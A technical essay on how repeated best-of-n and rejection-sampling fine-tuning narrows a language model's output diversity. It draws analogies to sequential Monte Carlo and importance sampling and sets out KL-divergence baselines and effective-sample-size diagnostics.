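# Monitoring diversity loss in iterated best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

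## The training loop and its likeness to sequential Monte Carlo

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so asking it the same question many times produces different answers, some better than others. In one family of training methods, developers sample several answers to each question, train the model further on the good ones (fine-tuning), and repeat the process with the improved model. This requires a way to score answers but no human-written solutions. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that compares the final answer with a known correct answer.

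Repeated passes can make the model's output less varied, because each pass trains it on a selected part of its own output, and any kind of answer that the selection misses tends to become rarer in the next pass. This loss matters most when users can make many attempts at a problem. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lean, software that checks formal mathematical proofs automatically. Proving a hard theorem may require a rare line of argument, and a model that now produces only one style of proof can then fail however often it tries. Researchers usually measure success over many attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct.

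A similar loss of diversity occurs in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that repeatedly weight, copy and discard samples in a population. Statisticians have developed diagnostics for this loss. Whether these diagnostics apply to language models depends on how closely a round of training resembles a step of SMC.

### One round for one prompt

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a prompt that asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, which is 2,500. Three answers pair numbers from the two ends (1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on). Two use the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One adds the numbers in order. These six reach 2,500, and the other two contain mistakes and end on wrong totals.

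In best-of-n selection, here with n = 8, a reward model scores all eight answers and the developers keep only the top one. If that is one of the two n² answers, the other seven are discarded, including five correct ones. The kept answers from thousands of prompts form a training set. Fine-tuning on this set, called the refit, raises the probability of each kept answer given its prompt, and the refitted model generates the eight answers for the next round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a production version at Meta. For each prompt, the team picks a suitable model from a pool, draws k candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest reward only if it clears a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the prompt adds nothing to the training set.

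In rejection sampling with an answer checker, a program instead compares the final number in each of the same eight answers with 2,500, and the developers keep all six that match. The training set now contains the pairing method three times, the n² rule twice and plain addition once, and a model refit faithfully to this set would produce the three methods in about those proportions.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, followed this recipe on a synthetic counting task where each answer is a single integer. He drew 192 answers to each of 100 prompts from a small open model, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and fine-tuned on the remaining 7,961. Hard prompts, which the model had solved at most once in eight tries, made up 34 of the 100 but supplied only 595 of the kept answers. Five prompts supplied none. A second experiment repeated the loop for three rounds with 64 answers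 per prompt per round. Each round sampled from the latest model and continued its training.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) points out that statisticians use "rejection sampling" to mean a procedure that accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a given target distribution exactly, while people who work on language models often use it to mean best-of-n. The two usages coincide when answers are checked only as right or wrong and the reasoning almost determines the final answer. Keeping every correct answer then gives true samples from the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, whereas keeping only the answer with the best graded score does not.

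### Versions of the loop and their present use

The published versions differ mainly in how they select samples and which model they fine-tune. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) compares most of them and introduces another, ReST-EM.

- Expert iteration adds a search procedure, such as Monte Carlo tree search, to find better outputs than the model alone would produce, and then trains the model to imitate them.
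- STaR takes a single most-probable solution per problem, supplies the correct answer as a hint where the model failed, and fine-tunes the original model afresh each round.
- RAFT keeps the highest-reward answer to each prompt and works through the prompts in small batches.
- ReST fine-tunes several times on each set of samples, with a rising reward threshold, and carries on from the previous round's model.
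- ReST-EM keeps whatever passes a yes-or-no check and goes back to the base model for every refit.
- In BOND the refit aims at the whole distribution of best-of-n answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use a small n and periodically replace the model that supplies the n answers with the current one.

Recent model reports combine such loops with reinforcement learning (RL), which updates the model continually from the rewards of fresh samples. Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of a social-chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They rebuilt the set of selected answers from recent user traffic at each update, and ran preference training and RL after the fine-tuning. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes two uses of rejection sampling between stages of fine-tuning and RL. Adding one such iteration raised the average score on mathematical benchmarks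 from 60.37 to 62.24. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes running RL on agent tasks until progress slowed, replacing the earlier fine-tuning data with answers from the RL-trained model, fine-tuning on those answers and then resuming RL.

The practice is common but not universal. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, and replaces an earlier mixed RL stage with distillation. Filtering loops have outperformed RL in some direct comparisons and done worse in others. On Chaudhry's counting task, accuracy was 66.9% after one round of filtering, 70.1% after three rounds, and 77.8% with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. That test covered only one small model and one synthetic task. Yao and colleagues refined RAFT to choose the number of samples for each prompt based on its difficulty and its contribution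 to the training signal. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning with Qwen models, this version sometimes outperformed GRPO.

### Four particles

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates a sequence of probability distributions with a population of samples, called particles. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) lists three ingredients: a rule for moving the particles, a rule for weighting them and a resampling scheme.

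Sequential Monte Carlo can track a boat on a river with four particles, A to D, each a guess at the boat's position. After a depth sounding, each particle gets a weight according to how well it fits the measurement: 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. Resampling draws four new particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to these weights. A typical draw is A, A, B, C. D is gone, and the four new particles have equal weight. The move step then shifts each particle by a random amount that reflects how boats travel, so the two copies of A separate. The cycle repeats with the next sounding.

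Two things can go wrong. The first, weight degeneracy, occurs when nobody resamples. If ten soundings in a row favoured the four guesses in the ratio above, A would hold over 99% of the total weight, and keeping track of the other three would be mostly wasted effort. Macfarlane, Toledo and colleagues (2024) note in *SPO* that the variance of the weights is bound to grow over successive updates, so degeneracy sets in sooner or later. SMC users monitor it with the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread.

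Resampling fixes this but causes path degeneracy, the loss of distinct ancestors. In the boat example, the second draw might leave three descendants of A and one of B, and the third only descendants of A. The four particles would still sit at different places with equal weights, so the weights would not reveal that all four came from one original guess. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) treats path degeneracy as the same underlying problem in a new form. Lindsten (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo methods*, shows a run of 30 particles over 25 steps in which all the surviving paths share one ancestor at step 6.

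Path degeneracy is the more worrying pattern for a language model, because the model may have inherited a single solution method even when its answers differ in wording and all earn full reward.

### What corresponds to what

Researchers already use SMC on language models and other learned policies, but within a single act of generation or planning. In *Sampling for Quality* (2026), the particles are partial answers that the model extends piece by piece, without any training. Macfarlane and colleagues use SMC inside expert iteration. Their particles are simulated action sequences, and the policy is refit to favour the first actions of the surviving sequences. In the comparison made here, one SMC step is a full round of sampling, selection and fine-tuning.

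| Training loop | SMC | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | Particle | Each prompt has its own population, but all prompts share one model |
| Reward score or answer check | Weight | A checker gives only 0 or 1; best-of-n uses only the rank among n answers |
| Selection for training | Resampling | Selection discards but makes no copies; copies arise when the next model repeats the kept kinds of answer |
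| Refit | Move | A move shifts particles one by one; the refit changes the source of all future answers |

Singh and colleagues give the loop a mathematical form that brings out the likeness. With a non-negative reward, the ideal training distribution for the next round is proportional to the reward of an answer times its probability under the current model:

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward and p the current model. The weighting step of SMC also multiplies a distribution by a score and rescales it. Fine-tuning then fits the model to the reweighted distribution q. Singh and colleagues show that alternating these two steps, when both are exact, never lowers a bound on the probability of high reward. This guarantee covers only reward, so the model's answers can grow more alike without violating it.

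### Where the likeness fails

In SMC, surviving particles are copied exactly, and recording which particle descended from which takes almost no extra work. In fine-tuning, a kept answer only slightly changes the network's weights. The next round's answers therefore have no parent in the strict sense, and what the model learned from one prompt affects its answers to all the others.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured this side effect in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each problem, they counted the distinct final answers seen so far in training and compared this with the count from an equal number of base-model samples. On problems never solved during training, the trained models produced fewer distinct answers than the base models. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, so the drop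 must have come from training on other problems. The experiment used RL, and filtered fine-tuning may lose a different amount of diversity. But it also learns nothing directly from unsolved prompts and updates weights shared across all prompts, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the effect.

The sharing also gives some prompts more influence than others. Yao and colleagues explain that drawing the same number of samples for every prompt tilts the kept answers toward easy prompts, because more of their samples pass. Chaudhry's 595 out of 7,961 is an example. This does not arise in ordinary SMC, which follows one population with one set of weights.

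The move step also differs. Statisticians can design a move that changes duplicated particles at random and leaves the target distribution intact (a rejuvenation move). Fine-tuning may not preserve the target, because its result depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the starting model. In Chaudhry's experiment, one refit hardly changed accuracy when the model gave its single most probable answer. Accuracy over random samples rose from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but the model had also learned to finish its answers more often and to state them on a marked line, and Chaudhry could not separate the gain from the effect of these changes. Singh and colleagues found that returning to the base model each round, rather than continuing from the previous round's model, gave similar results on the trained task and much better ones on other tasks.

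Many loops also lack a stated target distribution. Their designers specify a selection rule and a number of rounds, and accept whatever distribution results. Kruszewski and colleagues do state a target, which is the base model's distribution with the incorrect answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original relative proportions. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, it is the closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Fine-tuning on correct samples drawn once from the base model trains the model toward this target. From the second round on, the samples come from a model that has already changed, and an unweighted filter does not correct for the change.

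### Adaptive importance sampling, a closer relative

Adaptive importance sampling is another family of statistical methods in which the sampler itself changes from round to round. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) reduces it to three steps: draw samples from a proposal distribution, compute their importance weights, and adapt the proposal. A sample's importance weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal that produced it. These steps describe the training loop rather well if the language model is treated as the proposal and the refit as the adaptation.

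Within this family, the cross-entropy method is especially close to the training loop. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes it as fitting the proposal by maximum likelihood to samples from a series of increasingly strict target regions. Fine-tuning on selected answers also fits the model by maximum likelihood. Sequential importance sampling, the SMC-like alternative in the same comparison, instead resamples particles and moves them individually.

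Most training loops leave out the division by the proposal. Suppose the base model's correct answers to the odd-numbers problem split evenly between pairing and the n² rule, and after a few rounds the current model uses pairing 80% of the time. If the target is still an even split, pairing answers should have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the others 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, the two methods again contribute equally to training, though weighting can't recover a method that produced no samples. A filter that counts every correct answer once preserves the 80:20 split, even if it arose by accident. Kruszewski and colleagues include a version of the target-to-proposal ratio in their training signal, but cap it because very large ratios make the updates erratic.

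The idea of a lineage from SMC remains useful, although this comparison might seem to lose it. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Population Monte Carlo*, study a type of adaptive importance sampling that resamples explicitly, and observe that this removes poorly performing proposals and reduces diversity. They argue that a related algorithm, which refits a mixture of proposals with no resampling step, still resamples implicitly when it draws new samples from the refitted mixture. Sampling from a refitted language model has the same effect. Methods that were common in the training set appear often in the next round's samples, and rare ones may be missing by chance.

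### Four causes of narrowing

The number of distinct methods can fall for four different reasons, and a developer who mistakes one for another may apply a fix that has no effect.

Some narrowing comes from the reward itself and would remain even with unlimited samples, a flawless scorer and a perfect refit. Removing wrong answers causes this kind of narrowing, and so does a reward model that correctly reflects people's preference for short proofs. If the narrowing is unwanted, the developer has to change the reward or the strength of selection.

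Drift is random loss from finite sampling. If one method accounts for a tenth of a model's correct answers to a prompt, a training set with eight randomly sampled correct answers will omit that method 43% of the time, and a set with 64 will omit it about 0.12% of the time. This can happen even if the method's answers receive the same reward as the others. Under rejection sampling, drawing more samples reduces drift. Under best-of-n, raising n also makes selection stricter, so a developer who wants only to reduce drift should draw more groups of n and keep a winner from each.

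Verifier error occurs when the scorer accepts a response it should reject, or rejects one it should accept. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that works out 9 × 5 as 50 but still reaches the correct answer, 45. A check against the answer key accepts the solution, so the model trains on the false step. Errors in learned reward models are less visible. Nie and colleagues regard the twelfth version of the Meta chat model as a case of overfitting to the reward model during RL. The new model won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal conversations, and depth of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Drawing more samples in best-of-n doesn't correct a faulty scorer, and gives it more chances to select a response it has wrongly scored highly.

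Learner bias is whatever the refit adds or loses when the selected answers are sound and varied. One example is the spread of uniformity from solved to unsolved problems in Song and colleagues' experiments. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that RL tends to concentrate a model on some of the good answers because its implicit objective, the reverse KL divergence, puts little penalty on neglecting the rest. Fine-tuning on accepted answers minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises such neglect heavily. So when a loop of this kind narrows more than its training data did, the loss function is an unlikely cause, and the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice of starting model are the first things to check.

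## Predicting how much the reward filter should narrow the model

When a model's answers grow more alike, the developer needs to know how much of the change the reward alone would have caused. The developer can calculate this baseline before training by assuming unlimited samples and a refit that exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected answers. Real runs meet neither condition, and the gap between the observed and calculated narrowing shows how much finite samples and inexact refitting matter. The baseline uses the same scorer as the run, so it includes the effect of any consistent scoring mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires a second, more trusted scorer.

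### Best-of-n with a graded reward

Suppose that a reward model gives every possible answer to a prompt a different score. The reward quantile u of an answer is the share of the current model's answers that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.9 beats 90% of them. The quantiles of randomly sampled answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the reward. The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative of u^n gives the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer:

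selected probability / current probability = n · u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as common, median answers become half as common (4 × 0.5³), and answers at u = 0.1 become 0.004 times as common.

This formula uses only the rank of an answer. Sessa and colleagues point out that rescaling the reward therefore doesn't affect best-of-n if the order of the answers stays the same. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5, and selection keeps narrowing the model even after all its answers are good enough.

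The effect compounds quickly over repeated rounds. After one round, the share of answers below base-model quantile u is u^n instead of u. A second round of best-of-n on this new distribution reduces the share to (u^n)^n = u^(n²), and after t rounds it is u^(n^t). This means t rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^t from the base model. For example, five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to keeping the best of 1,024 base-model answers.

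The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the density ratio m · u^(m−1) over the selected answers. That is log m plus (m − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/m. Hence

KL = log m − (m − 1)/m, with m = n^t

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For n = 4, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Equivalent best-of-m | Divergence from base model (nats) | Median answer's rank among base-model answers | Chance of beating a random base-model answer |
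|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | top 16% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | top 4.2% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | top 1.1% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | top 0.27% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | top 0.07% | 99.9% |

The last column is m/(m + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the highest win rate best-of-m can reach. Rounds four and five together add 1.4 percentage points to the win rate and 2.76 nats to the divergence, which is a poor trade if the developer cares about variety.

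The n^t rule holds when each round samples from the latest model. A loop that always sampled from the base model would stay in the first row of the table. The rule still holds if each round restarts fine-tuning from the base model, because the restarted model learns from the latest model's answers.

Divergence is a useful common scale because it also applies to reinforcement learning. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. No real language model meets these assumptions. Still, if a run has moved much further from the base model than best-of-n would for the same gain in reward, something besides the reward has probably moved it.

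The divergence does not show which kinds of answer are disappearing. Suppose the base model solves a problem equally often by two methods, A and B, and that A's share rises steadily from 25% among the lowest-scoring answers to 75% among the highest-scoring. A's share is then 65% after one round of best-of-4 and 74% after three rounds, and it never passes 75%. The divergence keeps growing because the model is converging on the highest-scoring answers from each method. B would eventually disappear if A supplied all of the highest-scoring answers.

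A developer can make this prediction for any kind of variety by sampling many answers from the base model, scoring them, weighting each by m · u^(m−1) and adding up the weights for each method. The estimate gets worse as m grows, since a few top-scoring samples then carry nearly all the weight. Errors in the quantile u also matter more. At m = 64, misjudging a quantile of 0.99 as 0.97 cuts the weight of an answer by a factor of 3.6. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason to repeat a small n instead of using a large one.

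### Why the divergence formula is only an upper bound

The formula assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. Language models produce discrete text, so answers can repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is then an upper bound on the true divergence, although many earlier papers treated it as exact.

Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2^n. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. After one round of best-of-4, the exact divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. After five rounds, the exact divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.93.

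Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely single answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.001, the error for best-of-4 is at most 0.024 nats. For three rounds, with m = 64 in place of n, the same δ gives a limit of 8 nats, which is too loose to be useful, and δ would have to be about one in a million to keep the error below 0.01. A worked solution of several hundred words is often that improbable, but a final number, a multiple-choice letter or a label for the solution method is not. A developer who measured divergence over final answers and compared it with 5.93 would conclude that a completely collapsed model had hardly changed.

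Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate, which needs only the base model's probability ε for each selected answer:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^m · [log m + (m − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (m − 1)/m] + [1 − (1 − ε)^m] · log{[1 − (1 − ε)^m]/ε}

The developer averages d over the selected answers. In the two-answer example with m = 4, this gives 0.50 nats, much closer to the exact 0.46. The estimate never exceeds the simple formula. In tens of thousands of random trials, its average also never fell below the true divergence, but Beirami and colleagues have not proved that this always holds.

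### A fixed pass/fail check narrows only once

By contrast, a filter that only accepts or rejects answers is idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. Let Z be the probability that the current model's answer to a prompt passes. Filtering sets the probability of every rejected answer to zero and divides the probability of every accepted answer by Z. After an exact refit, every answer passes, so Z is 1 and a second filtering has no answers to remove.

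Kruszewski and colleagues' stated target is the filtered distribution, which keeps correct answers in their original proportions. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/Z), where Z is the fraction of the base model's answers that pass the filter. When six answers in eight pass, as in the odd-numbers example, the divergence is 0.29 nats from the first round onward. When one in ten passes, it is 2.30 nats.

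A fixed reward threshold works the same way, and a series of rising thresholds has the same effect as applying the highest one once. Even best-of-n doesn't change the mix of correct answers if the score is only 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random. Continued narrowing of the correct answers therefore depends on whether the score distinguishes between them. Both best-of-n and rejection sampling can use either kind of score.

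Fine-tuning usually moves the model only part of the way to the filtered distribution, which is why accuracy can keep rising for several rounds. If the refitted model is a blend of the old and filtered distributions, the mix of accepted answers stays the same, because both distributions contain those answers in the same relative proportions. The developer should therefore compare only accepted answers, separately for each prompt. Pooled figures can mislead because, once the model starts to solve harder prompts, the methods suited to those prompts are added to the pool, and the overall mix changes even if the mix for each prompt is constant.

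If the mix of accepted answers to one prompt keeps narrowing after the first round, a fixed check cannot be the reason. The possible causes are drift, a changing or noisy check, and the learner. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps separate drift from the other two, since drift should favour different methods in different runs, while the others tend to favour the same ones.

A noisy check can greatly reduce diversity over many rounds. Suppose a judge model gives a fresh, partly random verdict each time, and accepts a correct answer with probability 0.95 if it uses method A and 0.90 if it uses method B. Every round multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.95/0.90, so an even split becomes 57 to 43 after five rounds and 63 to 37 after ten. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same text would cause this loss only once, because the B answers that survived the first round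 would pass every later one.

### Where curated retraining ends up

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the rounds continue indefinitely. In its model, a user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward, so the best sample is the most likely to be picked but isn't always. The next model trains only on the picked samples.

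They prove that the model converges to the base distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and everything else disappears. The theorem assumes that

- the reward function stays the same and has an upper limit on the base model's outputs;
- the base model has a positive probability of reaching that limit exactly;
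- each refit reproduces the distribution of the picked samples exactly, which requires unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

The main step of the proof is that each round raises the average of e^r by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process can therefore stop only when every output the model can still produce has the same reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a round to leave the distribution unchanged. Correct answers under a pass/fail check meet it because they all receive the same reward.

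The limit gives little information about how fast a run approaches it. When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues note that the resulting distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. After ten rounds, a reward lead of 0.1 turns an even split between two outputs into 73 to 27. Under strict best-of-n, the size of the lead would not matter, and the weaker output would disappear far sooner. The right comparison for a run of three or five rounds is the prediction for that number of rounds and that selection rule.

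The second assumption is also weaker than it looks for language models. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and one with the highest reward has positive probability. But that probability may be so small that no sample of practical size includes that answer.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the probability the classifier gave to its most likely class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class shares became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.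 A reward for clear or confident writing could remove whole kinds of answer from a language model in the same way, and the developer could predict this only by calculating the weighted shares.

### Noisy, conflicting and changing preferences

Real scores often come from many people who disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theorem to raters with different tastes and random errors. When raters choose from a very large pool of candidates, only the outputs with the highest e^r averaged over raters survive. Varied raters do not produce a varied model, because an answer that a minority strongly prefers disappears unless its average ties for the highest.

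Zhao and colleagues also prove that the limit is unstable. If two outputs tie exactly, both remain, but if one has even a slightly higher reward, the other eventually disappears. The long-run prediction for near-ties is therefore only as reliable as the reward measurement.

The effect of deliberate manipulation is harder to predict. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction of users choose according to a different reward. The average true reward still rises if e^r under the true reward and e^r under the false one are positively correlated across the current model's outputs, but it may oscillate or fall if they are negatively correlated. This correlation can change during a run as the outputs change. For example, a flawed reward model may separate good answers from terrible ones but rank the good ones in the wrong order, which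 matters more once only good ones are left.

The prediction also depends on how a developer combines several rewards. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) pick one of two rewards at random for each selection, using the first with probability q. They prove that the model can then settle into a stable mixture of the outputs favoured by each reward, with those favoured by the first making up a share close to q. This requires that the outputs favoured by one reward score poorly under the other and that all remaining outputs lose probability every round.

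The CIFAR-10 experiment only partly supports the result. With a single reward, class entropy (a measure of how evenly the images spread over the classes, with a maximum of 2.30) fell to 0.03. With two equally frequent rewards it was 1.10, and with five it was 1.69. But with q = 0.3 it was only 0.04, although a 30:70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The less frequent preference had almost disappeared, so a developer shouldn't assume that shares will follow q when the split is uneven.

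The outcome is different when two preferences are applied one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public selects second. Only the outputs that are favourites of both survive, if there are any. Otherwise, the owner decides which outputs survive and the public only chooses among them.

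Finally, the reward may change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues let users' preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. Any output with a large enough early lead, both in the model and in users' preferences, can then take over completely, so the end point depends on the start. Something similar could happen if a team retrains its reward model on reactions to its model's answers. The team would then need to recalculate the baseline whenever the reward model changes.

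### How reference data changes the prediction

Many loops add a fixed set of reference data to every round, such as human-written text or samples from the base model. If these make up a fraction α of the training data, an exact refit gives

next model = α · reference distribution + (1 − α) · distribution of selected answers

Each kind of answer then keeps at least α times its share in the reference data. With α = 0.2, a method used in 10% of the reference answers keeps a share of at least 2%. The same minimum applies to mistakes in the reference data.

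Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the same end point from any start if the share of reference data, α, is greater than (K − 1)/K. For K = 4, this condition requires more than 75% reference data. Under the same condition, Ferbach and colleagues bound the divergence from the reference distribution. If K = 4 and selected answers make up a sixth of the data, the divergence never exceeds 0.92 nats.

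The 75% threshold is sufficient but probably much higher than necessary. Zhao and colleagues' separate proof for an unlimited number of candidates requires only that α be positive, that the reference distribution contain some highest-reward outputs, and that a few technical conditions hold. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, using two-thirds real images kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Reference data does not correct a bad scorer. Wei and Zhang show that the average true reward can still fall below that of the real data when the false reward is negatively correlated with the true one.

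### Choosing which variety to protect

The baseline predicts how much the model will narrow, but the developer still has to decide how much narrowing is acceptable. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. One prompt can require both consistency and variation. For example, an answer about managing severe chronic pain should always give the same safe dosages but can usefully present a range of treatments.

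*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories according to which differences between answers matter to a user. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, while a request to name any Spanish-speaking country has about twenty. A mathematics problem has one result but can often be solved in several ways. When a user asks for advice or opinions, the differences that matter are between points of view.

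For a factual question with one right answer, the reward is meant to remove every other answer. If all samples name the right country, the loop has worked, and there may be no diversity worth protecting except perhaps in the explanations.

On a contested value question, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, the reward should remove false claims about current law and incoherent arguments, but it should not settle the question. Yet if the reward model scores every answer on one side slightly above every answer on the other, a single round of best-of-4 turns an even split into 94 to 6. After two rounds, only about 1.5 answers in 100,000 take the lower-scored side. The baseline prediction includes all of this narrowing, so comparing observed with predicted narrowing would not flag it.

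The developer must also decide whether variety should appear as different positions in different answers or as several positions within one answer, a distinction Dhingra makes. If every answer is supposed to set out the main positions, it does no harm when all of them converge on that format, and the developer should monitor how many positions each answer covers. If individual answers may take sides, each side needs a minimum share across samples.

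The developer should make these choices for each group of prompts before the first round, then calculate what share each protected kind of answer would have after the last planned round. If any share would fall below its minimum, the developer should change the reward, lower n, run fewer rounds or add some reference data.

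## Effective sample size of the selected data

A real round trains on a limited number of answers per prompt, and the selection rule may give most of the influence to one or two of them. Effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the influence is spread. Suppose four answers have normalised weights (weights that add up to 1) of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. ESS is one over the sum of the squared weights:

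ESS = 1 / (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The four answers count as about 1.9 equally weighted ones. This count would be 4 if all four had equal weight and 1 if a single answer had all the weight.

SMC users calculate ESS to decide when to resample, and a common rule is to resample when it falls below half the number of particles. The four guesses at the boat's position had weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives an ESS of 2.7. This is above the threshold of 2, so the rule would not trigger resampling. A second sounding with likelihoods in the same ratio as these weights would lower the ESS to 1.9 and trigger it.

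### Where the formula comes from

The statistician Augustine Kong introduced the idea in 1992 for importance sampling. Kong asked how many direct draws from the target would estimate some average equally well:

ESS = N × (variance of the estimate from N direct draws) / (variance of the estimate from N weighted draws)

Usually neither variance can be calculated, so statisticians use the formula with squared weights as an approximation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the derivation and list its simplifications. The derivation ignores the bias of the weighted estimate, which can be large when there are few samples. It treats all samples as independent draws from a single proposal, which is rarely true in SMC. It also twice replaces an exact expression with the first terms of a series, and Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994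 that the omitted terms might not be negligible. The final step to the familiar formula appears in neither early paper, and the only source Elvira and colleagues could find for it was a 2010 blog post by one of the three.

*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) shows that a higher ESS always means a smaller Euclidean distance between the actual weights and equal weights. Interpreting ESS as a measure of how equal the weights are is safer in a training loop, which usually has no stated target and isn't estimating an average.

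### What high and low values show

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that a low ESS is a sign that the method is malfunctioning, but a high ESS does not prove that it is working well.

The warning about high values applies to language models because the formula uses only the weights. Eight copies of one answer therefore have the same ESS as eight different answers with the same weights. Martino and colleagues consider it desirable that repeating a whole set of weights doubles the ESS, so a developer could double the ESS of a fine-tuning set by including every selected answer twice.

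ESS can also be high when rare answers are missing. Elvira and colleagues draw samples directly from a bell-shaped target, so all weights are equal and ESS equals N. The relative error in the estimated probability of extreme values still grows without limit as the values become more extreme. Similarly, if one in 1,000 of a model's correct answers uses a certain method, a set of 100 accepted answers has an ESS of 100 but a 90% chance of missing that method.

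Low values are a less reliable warning than the rule of thumb suggests. Elvira and colleagues also estimate the mean of the bell curve from a proposal wider than the target. When the proposal is twice as wide and N is large, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 0.66N, but the weighted draws estimate the mean more precisely than N draws taken directly from the target would.

In training, a higher effective sample size (ESS) can accompany less balanced data. If a model has drifted until 80 of its 100 accepted answers use pairing, importance weights that restore an even split reduce the ESS from 100 to 64.

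### Alternative measures

Two other measures use the same weights but treat dominant ones differently. Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the weights, is 2.6 for the four answers above. One over the largest weight is 1.4. *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (Huggins and Roy, 2015) shows that ordinary ESS and one over the largest weight belong to one family, in which the second is never larger than the first.

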